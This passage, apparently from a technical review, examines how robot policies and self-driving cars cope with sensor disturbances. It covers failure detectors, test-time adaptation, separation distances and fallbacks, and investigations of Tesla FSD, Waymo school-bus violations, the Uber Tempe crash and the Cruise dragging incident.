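In the LIBERO-Plus experiment, the added demonstrations did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success from new poses rose by 8.6 points, to only 30.3%. The same retrained model did no better than the original in LIBERO-RIG's tests of hardware faults that leave the images unchanged. RobustVLA did not train on external pushes, and it raised success under simulated pushes from 37.1% to 40.8%. This 3.7-point gain is much smaller than the 73-point gain for dead pixels, though Guo and colleagues present it as evidence that the method generalises.

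Guo and colleagues also argue that robustness to one kind of disturbance helps with others, but the averages support this in only one direction. Training on perturbed inputs alone raised success under action perturbations by four points, while training on perturbed actions alone slightly lowered the average for images. Success with dead pixels doubled to 40.8%, while success with shifted images fell from 74.6% to 63.2%.

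The strongest evidence for wider benefits comes from the demonstrations that the second person disturbed. When one camera was blacked out, a fault the second person never imitated, the robot trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 55% of trials, while the robot trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in none. Hands and moving objects had often blocked a camera during the disturbed demonstrations, which may have taught the network to use whichever view was clear. However, the size of this advantage is hard to interpret because the ordinary training data were so narrow.

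Gains carry over more readily to new examples of a familiar kind. CECP cooperated well in kitchens it had never trained in, and w²VLA lost only 8.3 points when cans and toothpaste replaced the vegetables in its training data. It always chose the right movement, but failed when an object's shape required a different grip. Developers who expect blur can train for it with some confidence, but that training is unlikely to protect the robot when someone knocks the camera.

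## Detecting and handling trouble during operation

Any robot will eventually meet a disturbance that its training did not cover. It then has to detect the problem, correct its input or take new readings, limit its movements in the meantime, and switch to a fallback if it still cannot continue.

Runtime monitors detect problems while a robot or vehicle is operating. The simplest ones check the sensors for faults such as a dark or frozen image. US regulators have investigated whether Tesla's cars detect degraded camera views well enough. A robot can still fail when its sensors work, so other monitors check the policy that chooses its actions. Priyadershi and Frtunikj proposed doing this for a driving model by looking for changes in its explanations.

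### Failure detectors for robot policies

Many failure detectors learn from examples of failure, but there are more ways to drop a cup than anyone can record. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a detector called FAIL-Detect that learns only from successful runs. They compared several warning scores. The most consistent one uses a network *f* that learns to turn each observation *o* from the demonstrations into random noise:

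*z* = *o* + *f*( *o* ),  score = ‖*z*‖²

If the observation resembles the training data, *z* looks like ordinary random noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to give a longer *z* and so a higher score.

The alarm threshold changes during the task, since a precise step may raise the score even when it goes well:

thresholdₜ = μₜ + *h* · *s*ₜ

Here μ is the average score of successful runs at time *t*, and *s* describes how much those scores vary. The software then uses a second group of successful runs to set *h* so that about 95% of them stay below the threshold throughout. This technique is called conformal prediction, and KnowNo uses it too. If later runs resemble the calibration runs, at most about 5% of successful ones will set off a false alarm. That could still mean two false alarms a day for a robot that completes 40 tasks in that time.

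The guarantee also depends on having enough calibration runs. In five of the eight set-ups on a physical robot, the second group contained only 12 to 18 runs. With 12 runs, even a threshold that none of them crosses leaves a 1 in 13 (8%) chance that the next successful run will cross it.

Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. A developer has to choose one score before knowing which will do best on a given task, and so should expect somewhat lower accuracy. If false alarms stayed at 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean detecting 57% of failures.

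False alarms became much more common when conditions changed. The physical robot had to fold a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula, or wipe up a spill with a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, some versions of the detector flagged almost every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successes were slow or jerky, so an alarm was somewhat reasonable. Resetting the thresholds using successful runs from the changed conditions helped, but no such runs are available when a robot first encounters a new condition.

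*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which may receive instructions for tasks the detector was not trained on. The detector is a small network that reads the VLA's internal activations just before they become actions. It is trained on successful and failed runs of several tasks. The best version converts the activations into a value between 0 and 1 at each step and keeps a running total. This adds less than a millisecond.

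In LIBERO, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest, and a detector that only counted time would look perfect. *SAFE* avoids this by judging all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one. On simulated tasks that the detector had not been trained on, its AUC averaged 0.78. On a physical arm, none of the detectors tested exceeded an AUC of 0.64 on new tasks. If the scores of successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of successes would catch about 42% of failures at an AUC of 0.78 and 22% at 0.64.

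The thresholds came from successful runs of familiar tasks and did not always work for new tasks. In three of the five test settings, the detector raised more false alarms than the chosen limit allowed.

Both detectors look for signs that the robot is having trouble. Neither experiment tested whether they would detect the error when a robot smoothly and confidently fetches the wrong cup.

### How far a robot moves before the alarm

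A late alarm matters because the robot keeps moving until it sounds. The score that Xu and colleagues favour takes about 0.04 seconds to compute. STAC, an earlier method that samples 256 possible action sequences and compares them with the previous ones, takes 1.45 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers 2 centimetres in 0.04 seconds and 73 centimetres in 1.45 seconds. With the same delays, a car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre and 20 metres before it starts to brake.

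The interval between images adds to the delay. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026), the physical arm carries out 25 actions at 30 per second before its policy uses a new image. If a fault appears just after one image, the policy cannot react for 0.83 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 42 centimetres in that time.

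The score may also take time to rise. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the alarm went off as a part slipped from the gripper or as a towel fold failed. An alarm at that moment can stop the robot from carrying on with an empty gripper, but it comes too late to prevent the drop. *SAFE* compares its alarms with when people judged that a run had failed, and suggests that some alarms came early enough to prevent the failure.

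### Adapting to a blurred image

After an alarm, the robot can try to repair its input, most obviously by washing the lens if it can. Test-time adaptation adjusts the network rather than the image, during operation and without new labelled data.

Lee and colleagues correct the robot's policy using actions that it planned but never carried out. One of their simulated policies, SmolVLA, predicts 50 actions, performs eight and then plans again, which leaves 42 unused. If the image blurs before the policy plans again, the unused actions are still based on a clear view. The software slightly adjusts the network so that its plan from the blurred image moves closer to the unused actions, and then generates a new plan. The process repeats at the next step with unused actions from the adjusted network.

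They tested this on LIBERO's Long suite with four kinds of blur and with fog, each starting partway through the task. With adaptation, SmolVLA's average success rate rose from 43.9% to 53.2%, compared with 71.5% on clear images. GR00T N1.7's rose from 58.7% to 66.0%, compared with 81.5% on clear images. For both models, adaptation recovered about a third of the drop in success rate.

On the physical arm, blur, fog, darkness or a mesh over one camera interrupted three tasks. Adaptation raised the average progress score from 0.49 to 0.61 and the number of complete successes from 21 to 47 out of 240 trials, but the robot still failed to complete the task in about four out of five trials.

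A separate check triggers adaptation based on how much the image features have changed since the last plan. It went off in 26.5% of undisturbed SmolVLA runs, which would be too often if every alarm stopped the robot, but here success on clear images fell by only one percentage point. With GR00T N1.7, the check missed about a quarter of the disrupted runs, mostly those with motion blur or fog.

A SmolVLA planning step that includes the adjustment took 0.56 seconds on a data-centre processor, compared with 0.13 seconds normally, and the robot waits until the step is finished. The cups don't move during that wait, but a hand moving at one metre per second would travel 56 centimetres.

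### Adapting to a wrong signal

The leftover plan helps because it comes from a clear image of the same scene. Lee and colleagues also gave SmolVLA other plans to learn from. Two of the success rates below are calculated from their counts of the runs in which each version succeeded and failed.

| Plan the network learned to match | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None (no adaptation) | 43.9 |
| Its own current plan from the disrupted image | 42.9 |
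| The previous plan with its actions shuffled | 41.1 |
| A plan from another run of the same task | 43.2 |
| The leftover plan | 53.2 |
| Its plan from a clean copy of the image | 56.9 |

Training a network on its own plan from a blurred image only reinforces any errors in that plan. The method in the last row needs a clean image, which a robot does not have during operation.

The adaptation pulls the robot towards a plan it made earlier from a clear image. If the lens is greasy from the start, the robot has no such plan. In a test of this case, success was 32.5% without adaptation and 32.9% with it. If someone moves the cup just as the image blurs, the earlier plan still leads to the cup's old position. A hand reaching into view might also change the image enough to start the adaptation, which would then pull the robot towards a plan it made before the hand was there.

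P²-TTA, the method in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, adjusts a driving network during operation using two signals. One rewards the network for being more certain about what it detects. The other compares the position the planner earlier predicted for the car with the position the car reached. After each small adjustment, the software checks whether it would have improved the earlier prediction, and undoes it if not. The paper reports that the method changes 0.11% of a network's parameters on average, but the counts it gives imply about 0.01%.

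In severe fog, the method reversed only 23.3% of the increase in collisions, compared with 57.6% of the loss in path accuracy. Both figures are averages that give each planner equal weight, however small its loss. Fog raised the path error of one planner, CoIRL-AD, by only about a centimetre, and adaptation recovered 91% of that. Fog also doubled CoIRL-AD's collision rate from 0.18% to 0.36%, and adaptation lowered it only to 0.35%. Fog affected ST-P3 most, raising its path error from 3.28 to 5.77 metres and its collision rate from 1.61% to 5.38%. Adaptation lowered these to 3.78 metres and 3.15%.

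The signals may explain part of this difference, because neither directly measures how close the planned path comes to an obstacle. A network can also become more certain of a mistake, such as taking a pedestrian for a shadow. In a test with heavy image noise, adapting the planner UniAD to the position signal alone recovered 20% of its lost path accuracy but raised its collision rate from 0.95% to 0.99%. Rewarding certainty alone reduced collisions but hardly improved path accuracy. Using both signals recovered 30% of the lost accuracy and removed 35% of the collisions that the noise had added.

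The position signal depends on knowing where the car is. When the researchers combined motion blur with typical position errors of one metre and heading errors of two degrees, UniAD recovered 57.5% of its lost path accuracy. It recovered 3.9% with errors of two metres and five degrees, and nothing with errors of four metres and ten degrees.

These tests used recordings of human driving, so the position signal compared the planner's prediction with the result of competent driving. If the planner instead controls the car and steers towards a kerb, the car ends up near the kerb as predicted, and the signal shows no error.

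In a small closed-loop test, five planners drove ten simulated routes with heavy image noise, and adaptation raised every planner's driving score. The number of routes with a collision fell for three planners, from seven to four in the best case, and did not change for the other two. But ten routes are very few, and where the researchers tried several settings, they reported the one with the highest score. One planner scored higher with noise and adaptation than on clean images (56.0 against 54.6), which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

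### Looking again

A robot that can move its camera may be able to get better data without changing its network. In active perception, the robot chooses movements for what they will reveal. Taioli's search planner, POMP-BE-PD, does this while allowing for the detector's errors.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the cup is on the table, 30% that it is on the counter and 20% that it is on the shelf. Its detector finds a visible cup 80% of the time and reports a cup that isn't there 5% of the time. The robot looks at the table and detects nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cup is on the table falls to

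0.5 × 0.2 / ( 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95 ) ≈ 17%

The counter rises to 50% and the shelf to 33%, so the robot should probably look at the counter next, unless the shelf is much closer. If it finds nothing on the counter or the shelf, the probabilities return to 50%, 30% and 20%, and the table is again the best place to look. A planner with no allowance for missed detections would have ruled out all three places by then.

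POMP-BE-PD also weighs the chance of finding the object against the distance the robot has to travel.

The planner uses a detection rate based on the detector's past performance. If grease on the lens has cut that rate from 80% to 40%, a failed detection should lower the table's probability only to 39%, but the planner still assumes 80% and lowers it to 17%. Looking from another angle makes a repeated error less likely, but it can bring the robot closer to people.

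### The separation rule

Industrial robots that share a space with people can use a rule called speed and separation monitoring, which sets a minimum distance between person and robot. The rule comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates this material in its second part, on robot applications and cells. The minimum distance is

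*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*ₕ + *Z*ᵣ

*S*ₕ is how far the person can approach before the robot has stopped, *S*ᵣ is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and *S*ₛ is how far it moves while stopping. *C* is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The last two terms are the uncertainties in the person's and the robot's positions.

Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the rule uses an assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second.

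| Part of the distance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Person's approach (1.6 m/s for 0.4 s) | 0.64 |
| Robot's movement before reacting | 0.10 |
| Robot's movement while stopping | 0.15 |
| Intrusion before detection | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty in the person's position | 0.05 |
| Uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.05 |

If fog or dirt raises the uncertainty in the person's position to 0.20 metres, the robot must keep 1.20 metres away. Each extra centimetre of uncertainty adds a centimetre to the required distance. If the increase goes undetected and the system still uses 0.05 metres, the robot will come 15 centimetres too close.

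The person and the robot both keep moving during any delay. Another 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 16 centimetres to the distance the person covers and 10 centimetres to the robot's. Waiting another half-second for a network to adapt would add a combined 1.3 metres. It is therefore better to leave the reaction to a separate safety system with a short, known response time.

The robot can also slow down. At half a metre per second with the same braking strength, it stops in 0.15 seconds, and the required distance falls from 1.05 to about 0.65 metres. Even with the larger uncertainty of 0.20 metres, the slower robot needs only 0.80 metres.

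The rule was written for industrial robots and is poorly suited to a robot working at a kitchen table. A person may be half a metre from the arm throughout the meal, so the robot would hardly move. For work at such close range, the same standard allows limiting the force and pressure of any contact instead, but those limits do not make it safe for the robot to carry hot tea.

### Choosing a fallback

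Slowing, stopping, handing over and calling for remote assistance each rely on something that must still be working.

| Fallback | What it relies on | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Sensors that still work at short range | The robot may still be doing the wrong thing, and a slow car can be hit from behind |
| Stopping | Working brakes and a safe place or posture | The machine, and anything it is holding, stays where it is |
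| Handover | An alert person with access to the controls | The person needs time to understand the situation |
| Remote assistance | A data link and usable images | The machine has to wait, and the answer may be wrong |

Slowing down helps a car whose sensors have lost range. With a half-second delay and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 52 metres to stop from 80 km/h and 31 metres from 60 km/h. If fog cuts the range at which it can detect an obstacle to 40 metres, it can stop in time from 60 km/h but not from 80 km/h. Slowing down does not help a car that fails to detect a pedestrian at any distance.

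When an automated car hands control to its driver, it has to keep driving safely until the driver takes over. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel, a car moving at 100 km/h travels 139 metres in that time. It may not be able to do so safely if a blinded camera caused the handover. A car should therefore request a handover early, while its other sensors still work, and have another fallback ready in case the driver does not respond.

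Remote assistance lets a person who may be many kilometres away make a difficult decision that a driver would otherwise make. It works best when the machine has already reached a safe state and needs only a decision, such as whether it may cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry. It is much less useful when the camera images are too poor to interpret. If a greasy lens makes two cups look like pale blobs, the assistant cannot tell which one holds the tea either. Fleet records also include cases in which assistants gave vehicles wrong answers.

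Stopping is the usual last resort, but it can be dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing or in front of an ambulance creates a new emergency. A drone cannot switch off its motors safely in flight, and a two-legged robot may fall over if it stops. A robot arm that freezes while pouring tea or gripping someone's fingers will keep pouring or squeezing.

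Designers need to decide what a safe stop means at each stage of a task. A car can keep an up-to-date path to the hard shoulder while its sensors work, so that it has somewhere to go if they fail. A kitchen robot serving tea can stop where it is and ask for help if it has not yet picked up the cup. If it is already holding the tea, it should tilt the cup upright, lower it slowly onto a surface it saw clearly a moment ago, and open its gripper before it stops.

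## Fleet records and incident investigations

Records of robots and vehicles in everyday use cover conditions that no tester chose and people who react to the machine and to each other. These records are harder to interpret than experiments, and their weight as evidence depends on who wrote them and at what stage.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. When it suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis before it seeks a recall. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. A recall report gives the manufacturer's account of a defect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has no enforcement power, but it determines the probable cause of the accidents it investigates. Its preliminary accounts describe what happened but do not give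 a cause. Final reports are slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects one of the reports discussed below to take 12 to 24 months.

### Crash rates of driverless taxis

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by a measure of exposure, usually the distance driven. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars and many crashes of cars with driver assistance. These reports alone are not enough to calculate a rate, because they omit driving without crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also publishes its mileage. Its system had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

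*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by a team at Waymo, covers driving up to January 2025 with nobody at the wheel. Injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent. Crashes with serious injuries were also significantly rarer, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common.

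To build the human benchmark, the team took crashes that people had reported to the police and divided them by estimates of the distance driven. They matched the vehicle types, road types and places to those of Waymo's cars. People do not report every crash, though, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so the human injury rate becomes

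rate = police-reported injury crashes / ( 0.68 × miles driven )

This adjustment raises the human rate by 47%. Even if the adjustment were entirely wrong, a reduction of 80% would only shrink to 71%.

The benchmark is an average over all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so a sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard. It also covers ordinary streets rather than motorways. It provides little information about deaths because they are so rare. US traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, and a fleet with the same death rate would still have a 30% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death.

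A low average can also hide a failure that occurs in only one kind of situation. Suppose a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year illegally passes a stopped school bus once a week, and one such pass in 500 hits a child. The fleet would hit a child about once in ten years, and until then the failure would add nothing to its injury rate. Koopman also points out that miles driven on old software provide no evidence about a failure that begins with new software.

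### Injuries from robots at work

Workplace records have no equivalent of miles driven, because nobody counts the hours people spend near robots. They show what kinds of injury occur but not how likely an injury is.

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national register of deaths at work and found 41 that involved robots. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, who was often maintaining it at the time.

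*Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers less severe injuries, using the reports that US employers must file after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. It identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these, with 66 injuries, mostly lost fingers or fingertips and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

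These accidents have little in common with a robot's misreading of a blurred image. A worker who reaches into a machine to clear a jam has often gone past the guard meant to keep people and robots apart, and the robot may then do exactly what it was programmed to do. The reports are too short to show whether a sensor or a prediction failed. They suggest that a test in which people keep to their assigned places will miss the situations in which industrial robots have hurt people most. They contain very little about newer robots that have no guard and take spoken instructions.

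### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes the car, but the driver has to supervise it. It relies only on cameras, which low sun or fog can partly blind. NHTSA began investigating in October 2024 after four reported crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately when visibility fell.

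By March 2026, the agency had narrowed its suspicion to a defect in the runtime monitor, the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver. The closing notice for this stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those that investigators had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla's records contained further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

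The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Tesla with FSD engaged struck a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic after an earlier accident in the sun's glare. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later and began updating its warning software the next day. Her family settled with Tesla in June 2026 on undisclosed terms, but the settlement does not establish what caused the crash.

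Tesla told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it installed. This is a weaker claim than saying it might have prevented them, and by Tesla's own analysis the update would apparently not have changed the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the update or on which cars.

The full count is probably higher than nine. Tesla could not uniformly identify all crashes with FSD engaged because of limits in its data and labelling, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. There is also no crash rate for poor visibility, since calculating one would require the distance cars drove with FSD in fog or glare.

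The investigation is now an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's opening notice (2026) extends the concern to the updated software and adds six more recent incidents. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, but this figure counts vehicles that have the system, whether or not they have had trouble with it.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 sets of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Investigators ask how long the system takes to notice an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage, and how often its alarms are right and wrong. They ask why a 2024 update changed one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what Tesla has done to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. They also request all material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us".

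Some of these questions concern the balance between false alarms and missed warnings. It is still unknown whether Tesla gave up useful warnings to avoid false alarms, and whether that contributed to any of the crashes. A timeline of Tesla investigations in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) lists no outcome for this investigation.

### Waymo and the school buses

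Drivers in the US must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do, and by mid-September most of its driverless cars were using it.

Waymo's cars also have a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to determine wrongly that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The car then drove past the bus's lights and stop arm to clear the road. It had already detected the bus and begun to yield, and the account describes no faulty sensor reading.

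On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus and halted. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency had one incident on file but considered earlier ones likely because of how far the fleet had driven.

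Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour that month while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated every car between 5 and 17 November. By then, cameras on the Austin school district's buses had recorded a series of violations. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, counts 19 and asks whether Waymo would stop driving at the start and end of the school day, as the district wanted. Waymo refused, according to Koopman. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the district also reported five November incidents that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software.

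On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The filing listed 12 police citations and no collisions. The cars had received the new software weeks earlier, so the recall did not change how they drove.

Waymo reported that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If any of those happened before the release, there must be at least one other cause.

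### Better or worse than human drivers?

Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that the company was confident its cars did better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they did perhaps ten times worse. The available figures can support either view, depending on the denominator used.

Blad cites a survey-based estimate that US drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. They drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, or 76,000 miles per violation. Austin documented its 19 violations by Waymo cars in about the first 14 weeks of the school year, when Waymo's whole fleet drove some 28 million miles, or 1.5 million miles per violation. By this calculation, Waymo's cars drove almost 20 times as far per violation as human drivers.

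But the violations all come from Austin, while the miles come from every city where Waymo operates. If Austin accounted for 5% of the miles, Waymo's rate would be about the same as the human rate, and if it accounted for less, Waymo's rate would be higher. Distance is also a poor measure here, since a car that drives mostly at night hardly ever meets a school bus. The right denominator is the number of stopped school buses each car has encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number on 3 December in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

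### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The same letter asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance when a car encounters a stopped school bus. Less than six weeks later, on 12 January 2026, an incident in Austin showed why this mattered. The facts below come from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

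On a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped on a street with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car set off past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

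The car behaved much as the research on asking for help recommends until it got the answer. It then drove on after a single "No", even though a wrong "No" could have led to a child's death. A more cautious design could accept one agent's "Yes" but require a second opinion on a "No" before the car passes a bus whose lights it may have seen flashing.

The NTSB has not determined why the agent gave that answer. The cause could lie in the video, the wording of the question, the agent's training or a simple slip. The software change in the recall addressed a different problem, in which cars moved off because their software determined that they were blocking the bus. In this case, a human agent told the car that there was no active bus signal.

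### Whether the recall worked

By late January, Austin had counted 23 violations. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026) reports that most of the incidents identified in the earlier investigation happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, and NHTSA wants to know why they continued.

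Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements can be true if later changes worked where the November update had not.

The absence of citations is reasonable evidence of improvement. Austin had been documenting about one violation a week, and schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, so at the old rate Austin alone should have recorded about 20 more. Even if only half of those had led to a citation, having none by chance would be very unlikely. This assumes that Waymo's cars met as many buses as before, that the police kept issuing citations, and that someone would have noticed any violations. Austin has cameras on its buses, but Koopman says that Atlanta's reports depend on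 people who happen to see a violation.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

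Waymo said that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy at impact that it would have had with that driver. The NTSB has not confirmed either figure.

The comparison also assumes that the human driver would have approached at 17 mph. NHTSA's investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), is partly about whether the car approached with appropriate caution, given that it was near an elementary school at drop-off time with other children nearby.

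Approach speed makes a large difference. Braking at a given strength over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes off

17² − 6² = 253

and 15² is only 225. A car that approached at 15 mph and began to brake at the same point would therefore have stopped before it reached her. The limit on that stretch was 25 mph, but it had been 15 mph until about 12 metres before the crash site. A slower car would also have arrived a moment later and found the girl in a different place, so this doesn't prove that it would have missed her. It does mean that quick reactions are only part of what to compare. A careful parent who sees a queue of cars outside a school might already be driving at 10 mph.

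### Dark traffic lights and flooded roads

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. According to Waymo's post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days later, its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

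Such a backlog grows when requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. If 20 assistants each need 15 seconds per request, together they can answer 80 a minute. At 60 requests a minute, cars seldom wait long. At 100 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes.

Rules for when a car should ask for help usually assume that each request causes the same delay, however many other cars are asking. That works while cars run into difficulty independently of one another. When one event causes difficulty for the whole fleet, each car's request delays the others, and a rule that is sensible for a single car can block a junction. Waymo said it had set up its confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and would adapt them to the size of the fleet. It planned to send its cars information about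 local power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a check at the junctions where other drivers are least predictable.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a later recall of Waymo's cars. On faster roads, the cars might detect a flooded lane that they could not safely cross, then slow down without stopping. Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed the recall in May 2026. In the meantime, it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps, according to NHTSA. These changes reduced the operational design domain, which is often the quickest remedy available and does not require improving how the cars assess flooded roads.

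### Tempe and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about eight metres in 5.6 seconds, but without that record the software could not work out that she was crossing. Depending on the label, it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along a lane. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from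 a crossing.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It did not brake for the next second, because Uber had added a delay to keep false alarms from causing sudden stops. The car travelled about 17 metres during the delay.

The NTSB named the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause, rather than the software. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. The discarded track was also a cause of the crash, but Uber knew that its software was unfinished and relied on the driver to catch its mistakes.

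On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car responded appropriately by braking hard, but still hit her. According to the company's recall report, which covered 950 vehicles, the software misclassified this as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over and clear the road. It did so with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres.

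Pulling over is often a reasonable fallback after a collision, and Cruise's software carried it out as designed. The fault was that the software had misidentified what had just happened. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and Cruise changed the software so that its cars would remain stopped after a crash like this one.

### What records can establish about causes

Vehicle logs can establish the order of events to a tenth of a second. In Tempe, investigators used them to connect each change of label with a lost track and a wrong prediction, which no witness could have seen. A company that finds the faulty rule can also replay the same encounter with the rule changed. Waymo's explanation of the school-bus failures is credible in that it specifies a software release, a mechanism and a date. However, it is the company's own account and does not explain the January case.

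Records are much weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Tesla's estimate that an update might have affected three of nine crashes and Waymo's estimate that a human driver would have hit the girl at 14 mph both come from simulations by the company under investigation. Outsiders would need the logs and the models to check these estimates. The public crash reports are not detailed enough, and Tesla has had its crash descriptions and software versions withheld as confidential.

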